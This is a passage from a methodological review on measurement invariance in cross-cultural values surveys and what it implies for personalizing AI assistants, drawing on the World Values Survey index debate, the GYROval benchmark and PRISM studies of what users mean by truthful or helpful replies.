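Only the three choice questions belonged together in every zone, and even they failed the tests of exact invariance. The comparative fit index (CFI) fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when Sokolov constrained the loadings to be equal across zones, and to 0.557 when he also constrained the intercepts. The usual limit for each drop is 0.01. A one-factor model with three items has enough free parameters to fit any such data perfectly, so the initial 1.000 is not evidence for the model.

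The choice component passed only the approximate Bayesian test, which lets all loadings and intercepts differ a little. For the ten zones, Sokolov assumed that 95% of the differences would lie within about 0.2 of zero. For individual countries, he widened this to about 0.44, which is large compared with the homosexuality question's average loading of 0.75 in the 2010–2014 wave. Four of the six survey waves then passed. The fifth wave passed when he let the homosexuality question vary freely, and the sixth passed only after he also removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

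In several Muslim-majority countries, views on homosexuality were almost unrelated to views on abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to Islamic law, which forbids homosexual acts but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. His estimates for Pakistan fit this explanation poorly. The homosexuality question's loading there rose from 0.01 in the 1999–2004 wave to 1.13 in the 2010–2014 wave, although religious law had not changed. A difference in sampling, translation or interviewing seems at least as likely an explanation.

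The practical damage to country averages was modest. The plain averages on choice correlated with averages from the Bayesian model at 0.91 to 0.94 in three of the four waves Sokolov compared, and at 0.82 in the fourth. The plain averages also overstated the link between pro-choice values and unwillingness to fight for one's country by about 13%.

### Reflective and formative measures

These tests assume that the index is a reflective measure, meaning that an underlying attitude produces the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. In a formative measure, the components define the construct, so they need not be correlated. Socioeconomic status is a common example. A pay rise increases a person's status without changing their education, and a weak correlation between income and education in some country would not be a reason to discard the concept.

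Welzel does not base the index on the consistency of its items. If the index is formative, meaning that its items together define it, the configural invariance test does not apply. Sokolov argues that the index is reflective, meaning that its items are indicators of an underlying trait.

The formative reading has its own problems. Sokolov (2021) points out in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that a plain average assumes the ingredients contain no measurement error and contribute equally. The ingredients also have to be comparable, just as incomes in different currencies must be converted before being averaged. If "abortion can be justified" brings to mind a medical emergency in one country and free choice in another, defining the index as a sum does not make the two countries' scores comparable.

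*A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* handles a similar problem sensibly. It leaves open whether the index, which counts words in company documents, is reflective or formative. It tests for invariance because other researchers treat the total as one quantity that is comparable between firms and years, but it warns that a failed test of the latent model does not automatically discredit the observed total.

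### Can good predictions vouch for a measure?

Welzel and Inglehart propose a different standard in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They would judge a measure mainly by its external linkages, meaning its correlations with the variables it should be related to according to theory. In a reply published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that the demand for internal coherence leads scholars to reject constructs with strong and meaningful linkages.

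Welzel and Inglehart also consider patterns between countries to be real in their own right. Choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among country averages. A country's institutions could encourage both, even if the people who support one often don't support the other.

In a 2021 article that calls non-invariance an overstated problem, Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic by-product of comparing groups with different averages on scales with a lowest and a highest answer. They defend this argument in *Against the Mainstream*.

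Meredith's S-shaped curve produces the same effect, and a yes-or-no question shows how large it can be. Suppose people say yes when their standing on a construct plus a random error exceeds a threshold, and that standing and error each have a standard deviation of 1 within each country. If the average standing equals the threshold in one country and is two units lower in another, 50% say yes in the first and 8% in the second. A straight line fitted to the answers against standing has a slope of 0.28 in the first country and 0.10 in the second.

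Welzel and colleagues are therefore right that unequal loadings don't prove unequal meanings. But when Sokolov tested the full index, he treated nine of the twelve questions as ordered categories, which largely accounts for this effect, and the index still failed. The effect also means that two people who differ by one unit will usually have more similar scores in the second country than in the first.

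According to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), Bart Meuleman and colleagues responded that violations of invariance distort empirical conclusions. Sokolov had already described one way this could happen. A bias that affects whole countries can produce the same correlations that Welzel offers as evidence of validity.

We can test both arguments with just four invented countries. The table gives each country's level of democracy, its average on a values index, and two possible explanations of that average.

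| Country | Democracy | Measured values | Explanation 1: true values + bias | Explanation 2: true values + bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.1 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.1 |

The correlation between democracy and measured values is 0.71. Under the first explanation, the true correlation is 1 and the bias only adds noise. Welzel has this situation in mind, where scores aren't fully comparable but the index still measures something real. Under the second, the true correlation is 0, and the bias creates the whole relationship by raising scores in the two more democratic countries and lowering them in the other two.

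Such a bias is plausible if people in less democratic countries hide liberal opinions from interviewers. Sokolov imagines a respondent who privately accepts homosexuality but, under social pressure, calls it completely unjustifiable. He expects this to distort the country's average only slightly, since tolerance there really is low. That is reasonable if such respondents are rare, but less so the more common they are.

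An invariance test wouldn't show which explanation is right either. If the bias shifts all items in proportion to their loadings, the index will pass under both explanations. If the bias affects the items unevenly, the index may fail under both. Welzel's argument is strongest when an index predicts many independently measured outcomes that no single bias is likely to affect, and weakest when the outcome comes from the same respondents in the same interview.

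Sokolov also simulated the rise in correlation from 0.22 among individuals to 0.62 among countries. He generated 100,000 people with two weakly correlated attitudes and split them at random into 100 countries, whose averages had a correlation of about 0.25. Adding a small bias to each country, similar for both attitudes, raised this to 0.55. But because the countries were random groups, their true averages differed little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the bias. Real countries differ much more in their values, so the bias would have to be much larger to have the same effect. Sokolov notes that the bias on a single question can reach a third of the answer scale.

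Another of his simulations is more relevant to preference axes. Three related attitudes affect an outcome, with standardized effects of 0.7, 0.3 and −0.3. Their average predicts the outcome fairly well, explaining 20% of its variation, but the three attitudes used separately explain 35%. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that all three affect the outcome in the same direction. Likewise, an axis for "need for autonomy" could predict choices overall even though one of its parts makes people less likely to choose the response the axis predicts.

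### Wider objections to invariance testing

Scholars of values have never agreed on the importance of invariance. *Clusters of cultures* compares three influential approaches. Shalom Schwartz accepts that researchers should not compare values whose meanings differ between cultures. Inglehart compares country averages without requiring invariance. Geert Hofstede relied on similar samples, surveying IBM employees with similar training and education in each country. Similar samples can't ensure that a translated question means the same thing to respondents in different countries.

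Didenko and colleagues list several other researchers, including Funder and Gardiner, who consider strict invariance too restrictive a requirement. The practical argument is that full invariance is very rare, so requiring it would rule out most comparisons people want to make. Biased comparisons are still incorrect, but the rarity of full invariance is a good reason to ask how large the bias is instead of stopping at a failed test.

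A deeper objection is that a failed test only shows that the gap between two groups varies from item to item. Researchers could still report the average gap, just as doctors report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. In the earlier example of four warmth items, group B's average was 0.15 higher than group A's because of the first item alone. That gap is a fact about those four items, and the partial invariance model removes it only by assuming that the first item is faulty. If the item asks about emojis, and emojis are part of warmth for group B, correcting for the item removes part of the construct.

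This objection is sound for someone who wants to describe answers to a fixed questionnaire. But a personalization system uses those answers to choose a response, so it matters why B scored higher, and neither the average of 0.15 nor the corrected zero shows the reason. If the reason is a liking for emojis, the system should add emojis and change nothing else. No adjustment is needed if the reason is a bad translation.

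Critics also point out that partial invariance and alignment can compare different countries on different items. Suppose the first item is faulty in Ben's country and the last item is faulty in a third country. The comparison between Ana's country and Ben's then depends mainly on the last three items, and the comparison between Ana's country and the third on the first three. Keeping all items avoids this inconsistency but keeps the bad translations, so a designer has to decide which problem is worse.

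In some cases the usual requirements are too weak. Researchers generally assume that scalar invariance is enough to compare plain average scores. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that with few answer categories, such comparisons need full strict invariance. With two categories, as in a yes-or-no question, scalar invariance doesn't even justify comparing the averages of the underlying factor.

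Equal loadings may also not be enough to compare how a construct relates to something else, such as age. If young people in one country like emojis for reasons unrelated to warmth, the emoji item will make warmth appear to decline with age there. A test that includes only the warmth items cannot detect this.

### A benchmark built on the index

The index also appears in research on language models. Didenko and colleagues built GYROval, a benchmark of 224 short scenarios that measures models on the two axes of the cultural map. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts screened them. Each scenario offers two defensible actions, and a model's emancipative score is the share of its answers that favour autonomy, equality, choice or voice.

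Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that the human index lacks invariance and that only its pro-choice part held up across countries. They focus on how twenty models rank, because absolute scores depend heavily on how a question is framed. The ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed the topic, the model's role, the sampling temperature or the language (English or Russian), although the scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

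A stable ranking could still result from a consistent bias toward one answer position. In 129 of the 141 scenarios whose answer options an automatic check could classify, the second option was the one that raises the score. The order stayed the same throughout the main run, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more emancipative and more secular on almost every topic. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include the sample size or which models it tested. No people have answered the scenarios, so the scores can't be used to place a model beside a country on the cultural map.

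### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

A designer who mainly cares about prediction might require only predictive invariance (the same prediction equation in every group) and skip tests of measurement invariance. The two properties generally conflict, as Meredith noted. Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that, apart from unusual special cases, a scale cannot have both when groups differ on the construct. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) explain in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that many psychologists had treated them as nearly the same property.

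An outline of the derivation starts from a scale with strict invariance. A person's score x and an outcome y, such as how often they choose warm responses, both depend on their true standing η by the same rule in every group:

x = τ + λη + ε

y = β₀ + β₁η + ζ

Here ζ (zeta) is everything else that affects the outcome. A developer cannot observe η and has to predict y from x. Let ρ (rho) be the reliability of the score, which is the share of its variation that comes from η. If η varies equally in both groups, the best straight line has the same slope in each:

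b = β₁ρ / λ

The line also has to pass through the group's average score and average outcome. If α is the group's average standing, this gives the line an intercept of

β₀ − bτ + β₁(1 − ρ)α

The last term depends on the group, so the intercepts of groups 1 and 2 differ by β₁(1 − ρ)(α₁ − α₂). This difference is zero only if the score has no error, the construct has no effect on the outcome, or the groups have the same average. If η varies more in one group than in the other, reliability also differs, and the slopes will normally be unequal.

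In the earlier example of two countries with averages of 3 and 4 and scores that are half error, setting τ = 0 and λ = β₁ = 1 gives intercepts that differ by 0.5. A designer could get one equation for both countries by using a questionnaire that gives people in the second country an extra point at every level of η. Their average score would rise to 5, and a line with an intercept 1.5 above β₀ and a slope of 0.5 would fit both countries, but only because the questionnaire measures them differently.

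Borsboom and colleagues consider this absurd for a test of ability, since people with equal ability would get different expected scores. They conclude that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test. They also note that predictive invariance depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they measure it. A warmth score might predict users' choices the next day equally well in two countries, but predict their satisfaction after a year better in one country than in the other.

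A personalization system can use a separate intercept for each country. But unequal intercepts could come from ordinary measurement error, a biased scale, or a real difference in how people make choices. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to study measurement and prediction in the same data.

*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) tested measurement invariance with admissions data from 176 American colleges and universities. It rejected invariance for the SAT mathematics test in 74.5% of comparisons between Black and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same standing on the underlying factor. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant group differences in the intercepts that predict first-year grades were no longer significant after the study accounted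 for error in the test scores. Measurement error therefore seems to explain some of the unequal prediction, and bias in the test may explain more.

### One threshold for everyone

Even a perfectly invariant scale produces different numbers of errors in different groups. Suppose a product gives warm replies to everyone who scores above a threshold. A person's chance of scoring above the threshold depends only on how much they want warmth, but wanting warmth is more common in group H than in group L.

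| Wish for warmth | Chance of scoring above the threshold | Share of group H | Share of group L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong liking | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| Mild liking | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Mild dislike | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Strong dislike | 5% | 10% | 40% |

In group H, 90% of the people who get warm replies like them. In group L only 68% do, because many more people there dislike warmth and some of them exceed the threshold by chance. The product also fails to give warm replies to 22% of the people in group L who like warmth, compared with 16% in group H, because most of those in group L like it only mildly.

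Borsboom and colleagues proved this kind of result for normally distributed attributes. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects some errors in the proof and extends it to many other distributions and to any test that people with more of the attribute are more likely to pass. It also relates the result to two 2017 proofs about algorithmic risk scores. These show that when an attribute is more common in one group than another, an algorithm whose predictions are correct equally often in both groups cannot in general also correctly identify the same share of cases and the same share of non-cases in each.

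Lowering the threshold for group L would give warm replies to more of its members who like warmth, but also to more who don't. It would mean treating users with the same score differently depending on their group, which many people would call unfair in college admissions. The stakes are lower for the tone of a reply, especially if users can change it themselves.

### How much invariance a personalization system needs

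A system doesn't need invariance between populations if it adapts to each user with an equation fitted to that user's own population. In the earlier warmth example, group B's scores were 0.6 too high. A developer with enough data on choices in group B would find that the right threshold there is 4.1 instead of 3.5, even without knowing that a translation caused the difference. The axis only has to predict choices within group B. One equation per country may still be too few, because a population can contain several groups that answer questions in different ways.

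To compare users from different populations, for example to say that Ana wants more directness than Ben, a developer needs scalar invariance or a correction for known differences in the intercepts. A system makes this kind of comparison whenever it recommends to Ben what suited users with the same score in other countries. Metric invariance alone lets a developer compare the gap between two users in Ana's country with the gap between two users in Ben's.

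Using a single threshold for everyone is fair in Meredith's sense only if strict invariance holds. Even then, error rates will differ between groups that want different amounts of warmth.

Of these options, fitting a separate equation for every population requires the least invariance but the most data, since it takes many recorded choices from each. A developer with ten thousand users in one country and fifty in another might keep the slope from the first country and estimate only a new intercept from the fifty. That takes far less data than a new equation, but it works only if scores relate to choices with the same slope in both countries, and fifty users may be too few to check this.

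## What people in 75 countries mean by a truthful or helpful AI

Statistical tests can miss differences in how two people read the same word, so researchers also need people's own explanations of what they mean. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public collection of such explanations from AI users. It links people's backgrounds and stated wishes to their ratings of language models.

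### Who took part and what they did

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first completed a survey in which they wrote a few sentences about how an AI language model should behave, whatever its task, and a few more about their own values. They also used sliders to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".

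Of these people, 1,396 then talked with language models. The instructions asked for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that divides their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice, including that the reply "was helpful and relevant to my request". The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

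Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a reply good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards. So two people who both score a reply 80 may have judged it by different standards. Kirk and colleagues list measurement invariance among the problems that may confound their conclusions, and say it might have been wiser to have people rank the replies as well.

Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38 at the time of the study, and nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Nine countries of birth account for 72% of the sample, and none of the other 66 has more than 19 people. Nine participants were born in India and four in China. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a university degree, and 59% spoke English as a native language.

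Nearly all the text in PRISM is in English, so the questions have no translation errors, but the data can't show what a Hindi or Chinese word for "truthful" would bring to mind.

### Sorting 1,500 answers by value

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers about how an AI should behave, which averaged 40 words. One researcher read them all and noted the themes in 400. The team also had a language model generate its own categories, but these became too broad or repetitive as it processed more answers.

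They settled on an adapted version of ValueCompass, a list of values that draws on Shalom Schwartz's theory. They added two categories, for behaving like a human and for seeking a relationship with the user. For each answer, the researcher then marked a value 1 if the person wanted it, −1 if they wanted the opposite, and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. Values the person didn't mention received no mark. The table shows the ten values people requested most often, with some names simplified.

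| Value | Share of people asking for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Help, friendship and love | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Protection from danger | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Careful judgment | 18% |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 12% |
| Equality and social justice | 12% |
| Understanding different viewpoints | 10% |

Participants disagreed about some values. For example, 131 wanted an AI to seem human and 76 wanted it not to. Another 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users.

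The percentages measure what came to mind, which can differ from what people want. Someone who has never used a rude chatbot may value politeness without thinking to ask for it. When asked directly, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. So most of the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness still want it.

To check the coding, a second person independently coded 10% of the answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

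κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If they would agree on 80% of answers by chance and actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The two human coders had an average kappa of 0.49, which is moderate. A language model that coded all the answers reached 0.51 with the first researcher, but she had seen the model's results before she did her own final coding.

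The two human coders worked from the same written definitions but had trouble agreeing on what counts as "helpful". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the coders disagreed mainly because each had a stable but different understanding of certain categories, including the one for help, friendship and love.

### Different ideas of truthfulness

Most people who asked for truthfulness wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves asked for several different things:

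- Some want an AI to collect the available facts, present all sides and leave the conclusion to them.
- Some want it to cite reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect a consensus among experts.
- A smaller group refers to science or to procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.
- Some want to hear what is true even if it is unpopular, and object to "political correctness" or censorship.

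Many also want the AI to admit when it doesn't know, which is compatible with any of these preferences. But the other preferences can conflict. Suppose a user asks about a theory that nearly all specialists reject. An assistant that reports the consensus and cites its sources will satisfy people who trust experts, but people who want all sides may find the answer incomplete, and those who want unpopular views may call it censored. All these users would get the same high score on a truthfulness axis.

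People can agree that a true statement matches the facts and still disagree about what the facts are or whom to trust, so these requests don't necessarily involve different meanings of "true". In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and treated the correct answers as propaganda. That person may understand "truthful" just as a doctor does. A clearer question wouldn't remove this disagreement, and personalizing the answer would mean telling the person something false.

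### Differences between people or between countries

The answers show that individuals mean different things by truthfulness, but not whether some meanings are more common in particular countries, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put all the meanings under one code and illustrated them with quotations.

Their regional comparison therefore measures who mentioned truthfulness, not what they meant by it. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for it than people from most other regions, after adjusting for age, education, English proficiency and other characteristics. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11 points more likely to. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They used the same data to decide which groups to keep separate and to test those groups, which makes chance differences look more convincing.

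Even if the difference for Latin America is real, it has at least two possible explanations. People there may care less about truthfulness, or they may care just as much but be less likely to bring it up. The second possibility resembles a lower intercept on a questionnaire item.

Coding each meaning separately would help, but the national samples are small. PRISM has 63 people born in Chile. If about half asked for truthfulness and fewer than half of those explained what they meant, there would be at most about 15 explanations to divide among four or more meanings. A difference between Chile and Mexico would have to be very large to be detectable.

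There is some evidence that the word "accessible" also means different things in different countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, a study in which members of the public in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, whereas the German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalization. This finding describes the participants, not their whole cultures. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, caution that country, language and values are not interchangeable proxies for culture.

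Coding free text can't replace an invariance test, however large the sample. In PRISM, each person wrote one short answer, and a coder recorded which values it mentioned, so there are no loadings or intercepts for truthfulness to compare. These answers are more useful for writing survey items. Researchers could ask separately about citing sources, presenting all sides and stating unpopular views, then check whether responses to those items correlate in each country.

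### Three readings of "helpful"

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea of measurement invariance to the people who rate responses for training language models. They point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If so, the raters are judging different constructs under one name, so their disagreement doesn't show that they want different things.

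The PRISM answers suggest that people may mean different things by a "helpful" AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that both people who wanted kindness and people who wanted a good tool asked for one.

Asking people the same question again later cannot detect that they understand a word differently than the researchers intended. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will probably still do so next month and give the same responses the same scores. Repeated questioning reveals random error, and this rater makes little of it. They could even look more reliable than someone who understands the word as intended but rates carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning, comparing factors between groups, or interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

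This problem is part of a broader argument that many ratings do not reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response:

| Type of response | What produces it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the way of asking and interpret with caution |
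| Measurement artifact | The task or question fails, for example because the person misunderstands the scale | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Use it for training and preserve disagreement |

If a rater has a private meaning of "helpful", their ratings are a faulty measurement, but they are consistent in the way Ghafouri and colleagues expect of a genuine preference. A developer who checked only for consistency would therefore keep these ratings and might personalize responses to fit them.

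Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether each PRISM participant scored very similar exchanges consistently. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the message, reply and model were identical, and the average difference was 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

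These cases may overstate how arbitrary people are. PRISM participants scored several replies side by side, so a plain greeting might reasonably score high next to poor replies and low next to better ones. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave anyone a reason for a preference. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to PRISM ratings in general.

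Inconsistent ratings can still affect training. PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI are. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

### The same ratings from different values or different meanings

Suppose Ana and Ben each tell an assistant they are worried because their father has just learned he has diabetes. They both see two replies, one that explains the disease and its treatment and one that offers sympathy and asks how they are coping. The survey asks them to rate how helpful each reply is from 0 to 100.

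| Reply | Informativeness | Support | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90 | 40 |
| Sympathy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 | 90 |

A simple equation reproduces all four ratings:

rating = 100 × (a × informativeness + b × support)

Ana has a = 1 and b = 0, while Ben has a = 0 and b = 1. But the equation doesn't show what these weights represent.

Differences in people's preferences could reflect different values, even when people agree on what "helpful" means. Ana and Ben may both take it to mean "gives people what they want", but Ana wants information and Ben wants comfort. The assistant should then give them different replies.

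The weights could also reflect what each person means by "helpful". Perhaps Ana takes it to mean informative and Ben takes it to mean supportive, but both would rather receive sympathy at a time like this. Ana would then rate the explanation 90 because it is informative, even though she doesn't want it. A system that personalizes by these ratings would wrongly send her the explanation instead of sympathy.

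Asking them to rate the replies again would produce the same numbers in either case. So would asking them to rate a hundred more replies, because both explanations use the same equation. Researchers would need to ask something different:

| Further question | If their values differ | If only their meanings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply would you rather receive? | Ana chooses the explanation, Ben chooses sympathy | Both choose sympathy |
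| How helpful is the sympathetic reply to someone who wants only comfort? | Both give a high rating | Ana gives 40, Ben gives 90 |

The choice shows what each person wants without using the disputed word. The question about someone else keeps the reply the same but specifies what that person wants, so Ana's own wishes should no longer affect her rating. If she still gives 40, she is probably rating how much information the reply contains. Researchers could also ask her what she meant by "helpful", although people can't always explain how they use a word.

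Ana and Ben could differ both in what they value and in what they mean by "helpful", so a single follow-up question may not be enough. For example, if Ana chooses the explanation, she wants information, but she may also use "helpful" to mean informative.

### Personalization or a better question

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that personalization may be appropriate if people want different things, but that designers should improve the question if people understand it differently.

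Designers may still need to personalize replies after they improve the question. Suppose they replace "helpful" with two items, "informative" and "supportive". Ana and Ben will now give nearly identical ratings, because they agree about what each reply contains. But if Ana wants information and Ben wants comfort, they still need different replies. The designers might miss this if they conclude from the ratings that the disagreement was only about a word. They still have to find out which quality each person prefers.

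The distinction matters less for a system that learns only from choices. If Ana picks the reply she would rather receive, the system can learn from her choice whatever she means by "helpful". Most of PRISM's ratings avoid the word too, because the slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" doesn't name a quality. The problem is harder to avoid with fixed axes, because designers have to name each axis, rate responses on it and often ask users where they stand. People can interpret the name differently at each step.

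It is also uncertain how much personalization would help PRISM participants. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on each person's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's ratings combined. People preferred both to a model without this training, but the personalized model was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings.

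This small gain could mean that most people want similar things from an assistant, even when they describe those things differently. It could also mean that the original study collected too few ratings from each person, about 49 on average, for the model to learn what was distinctive about them.

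## Stated priorities and the responses people reward

A profile on fixed axes often starts from what people say they want. PRISM participants rated the importance of several attributes before they scored any responses, so researchers can check whether those ratings match their scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made this comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* for 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

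Participants rated the importance of seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, variety of viewpoints, and fit with their own values. Average importance ranged from 54 out of 100 for fit with one's values to 90 for helpfulness. Many people rated nearly everything as important, so the researchers converted the ratings into relative priorities by subtracting each person's average from their seven ratings and dividing by the standard deviation. This also corrects for acquiescence.

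### Comparing responses to the same message

Chen and colleagues compared only responses that one participant received to the same opening message, using the equation

score = c + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here c is the same for all responses in one conversation, each x is a measured feature of the response, and each w is the weight people give that feature. The terms m and p account for which model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen.

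Suppose Ana scores everything 20 points lower than Ben, or asks harder questions. Either difference changes only c, so it doesn't affect the weights. The design therefore avoids the problem of unequal intercepts, but not unequal loadings. If Ben uses only the middle of the slider, the gaps between his scores will be small, and he will seem to care less about every feature. The researchers repeated their main test after rescaling each person's scores, and the result stayed the same.

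### What earned higher scores

Seven of the twelve features were meant to measure the seven attributes from the text alone. A program counted numbers and capitalized words for factuality, and phrases such as "on the other hand" for variety of viewpoints. The other five features were properties that were not in the survey. The table shows how much the score changed when one feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

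| Feature | Matching attribute in the survey | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Viewpoint phrases | Variety of viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

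Response length had the largest effect on scores, though the survey hadn't asked about it. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven that matched it. But PRISM's models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and the median response had 57. These results therefore show that people preferred somewhat longer answers when all the answers were short, and the same may not be true of long answers.

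People may also reward length because they associate it with other qualities they want. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so someone who sincerely says they want facts could score longer answers higher without thinking about length.

The weight on length also depended on the conversation. It was 1.68 points higher when people discussed controversial topics than in unguided conversations, and it rose by 1.38 for each standard deviation increase in the length of the opening message. A single position on a length axis would not capture these changes.

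### Three measures of one attribute

If stated priorities guide people's scores, someone who puts factuality high on their list should reward factual responses more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person's priority:

weight = β + γ × priority

If γ (gamma) is zero, the priority makes no difference. To estimate it, researchers need a measure of how factual each response is, and Chen and colleagues tried three:

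- **A text feature.** For factuality, this is the count of numbers and capitalized words.
- **A weighted set of features.** This combines all twelve features, with weights chosen to predict how strongly participants perceived the attribute in responses they had picked.
- **Other people's perceptions.** This is the average rating that other participants gave the model on the attribute. If they found a model especially factual, all its responses count as factual.

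The researchers built the weighted set and the perception measure from a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half. The table shows γ averaged over the seven attributes. γ is the number of extra points a person gives a response that is one standard deviation better on an attribute when that attribute is one standard deviation higher in the person's priorities.

| Measure of the attribute | All three measures in a joint model | Each measure alone |
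|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Weighted set of features | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Participants' stated priorities were clearly related to their scores when the qualities of a response were measured by how people perceived it, which suggests that participants had at least some insight into their own preferences. A researcher using only text features might have concluded from the same priorities and scores that people don't know what they want, because the word counts didn't capture what participants meant. For instance, the count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response.

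For personalization, this means that even a perfectly accurate profile is useless if the system's idea of a factual response differs from the user's.

People who valued an attribute favoured models that others found strong on that particular attribute, so the perception measure reflects more than general quality. Models rated highly on one attribute did tend to be rated highly on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92, but γ was still 0.29 after the researchers removed this shared quality. When they paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, γ averaged −0.06.

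The nature of the measure may not explain the whole increase from 0.00 to 0.85. An average over many raters contains less random error than a feature of one response, and this difference could also raise γ. The weighted set predicted perceptions poorly, and its result did not differ reliably from either of the other two. Even 0.85 is small compared with the 5.56 points for length.

The perception measure is also limited because it relies on different people perceiving the same qualities in a model. For fit with the participant's "values or cultural perspectives", γ was only 0.17, compared with 1.50 for helpfulness. The estimates are imprecise, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a model's fit with other people's values is weak evidence of its fit with yours.

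*PEARL* (2026) also treats stated preferences as informative about behaviour, using those of PRISM participants to help select responses for them. But it keeps only the 18.5% of interactions in which people gave clearly different scores to four responses, so its evidence comes from unusually clear choices.

### Asking for something concrete

PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer responses in this feedback. They identified at least one request for a shorter response from 7% of participants and for a longer response from 24%.

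People who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of requests. The relation was almost as strong when the researchers used only earlier conversations. Someone who asked for shorter responses in all their other conversations would be expected to give length about 6.2 points less weight than someone who made no such requests. That difference is enough to cancel the average preference for length, although hardly anyone asked for shorter responses so consistently.

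The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified, and about a quarter of the requests they flagged were false positives, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the seven relative priorities did not detectably predict the weight on length.

This result is a reason to prefer settings that name something users can see, such as ChatGPT's control for headers and lists. A designer will probably learn more by asking Ben whether he wants shorter replies than by asking how much he values directness.

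### Predicting unseen choices

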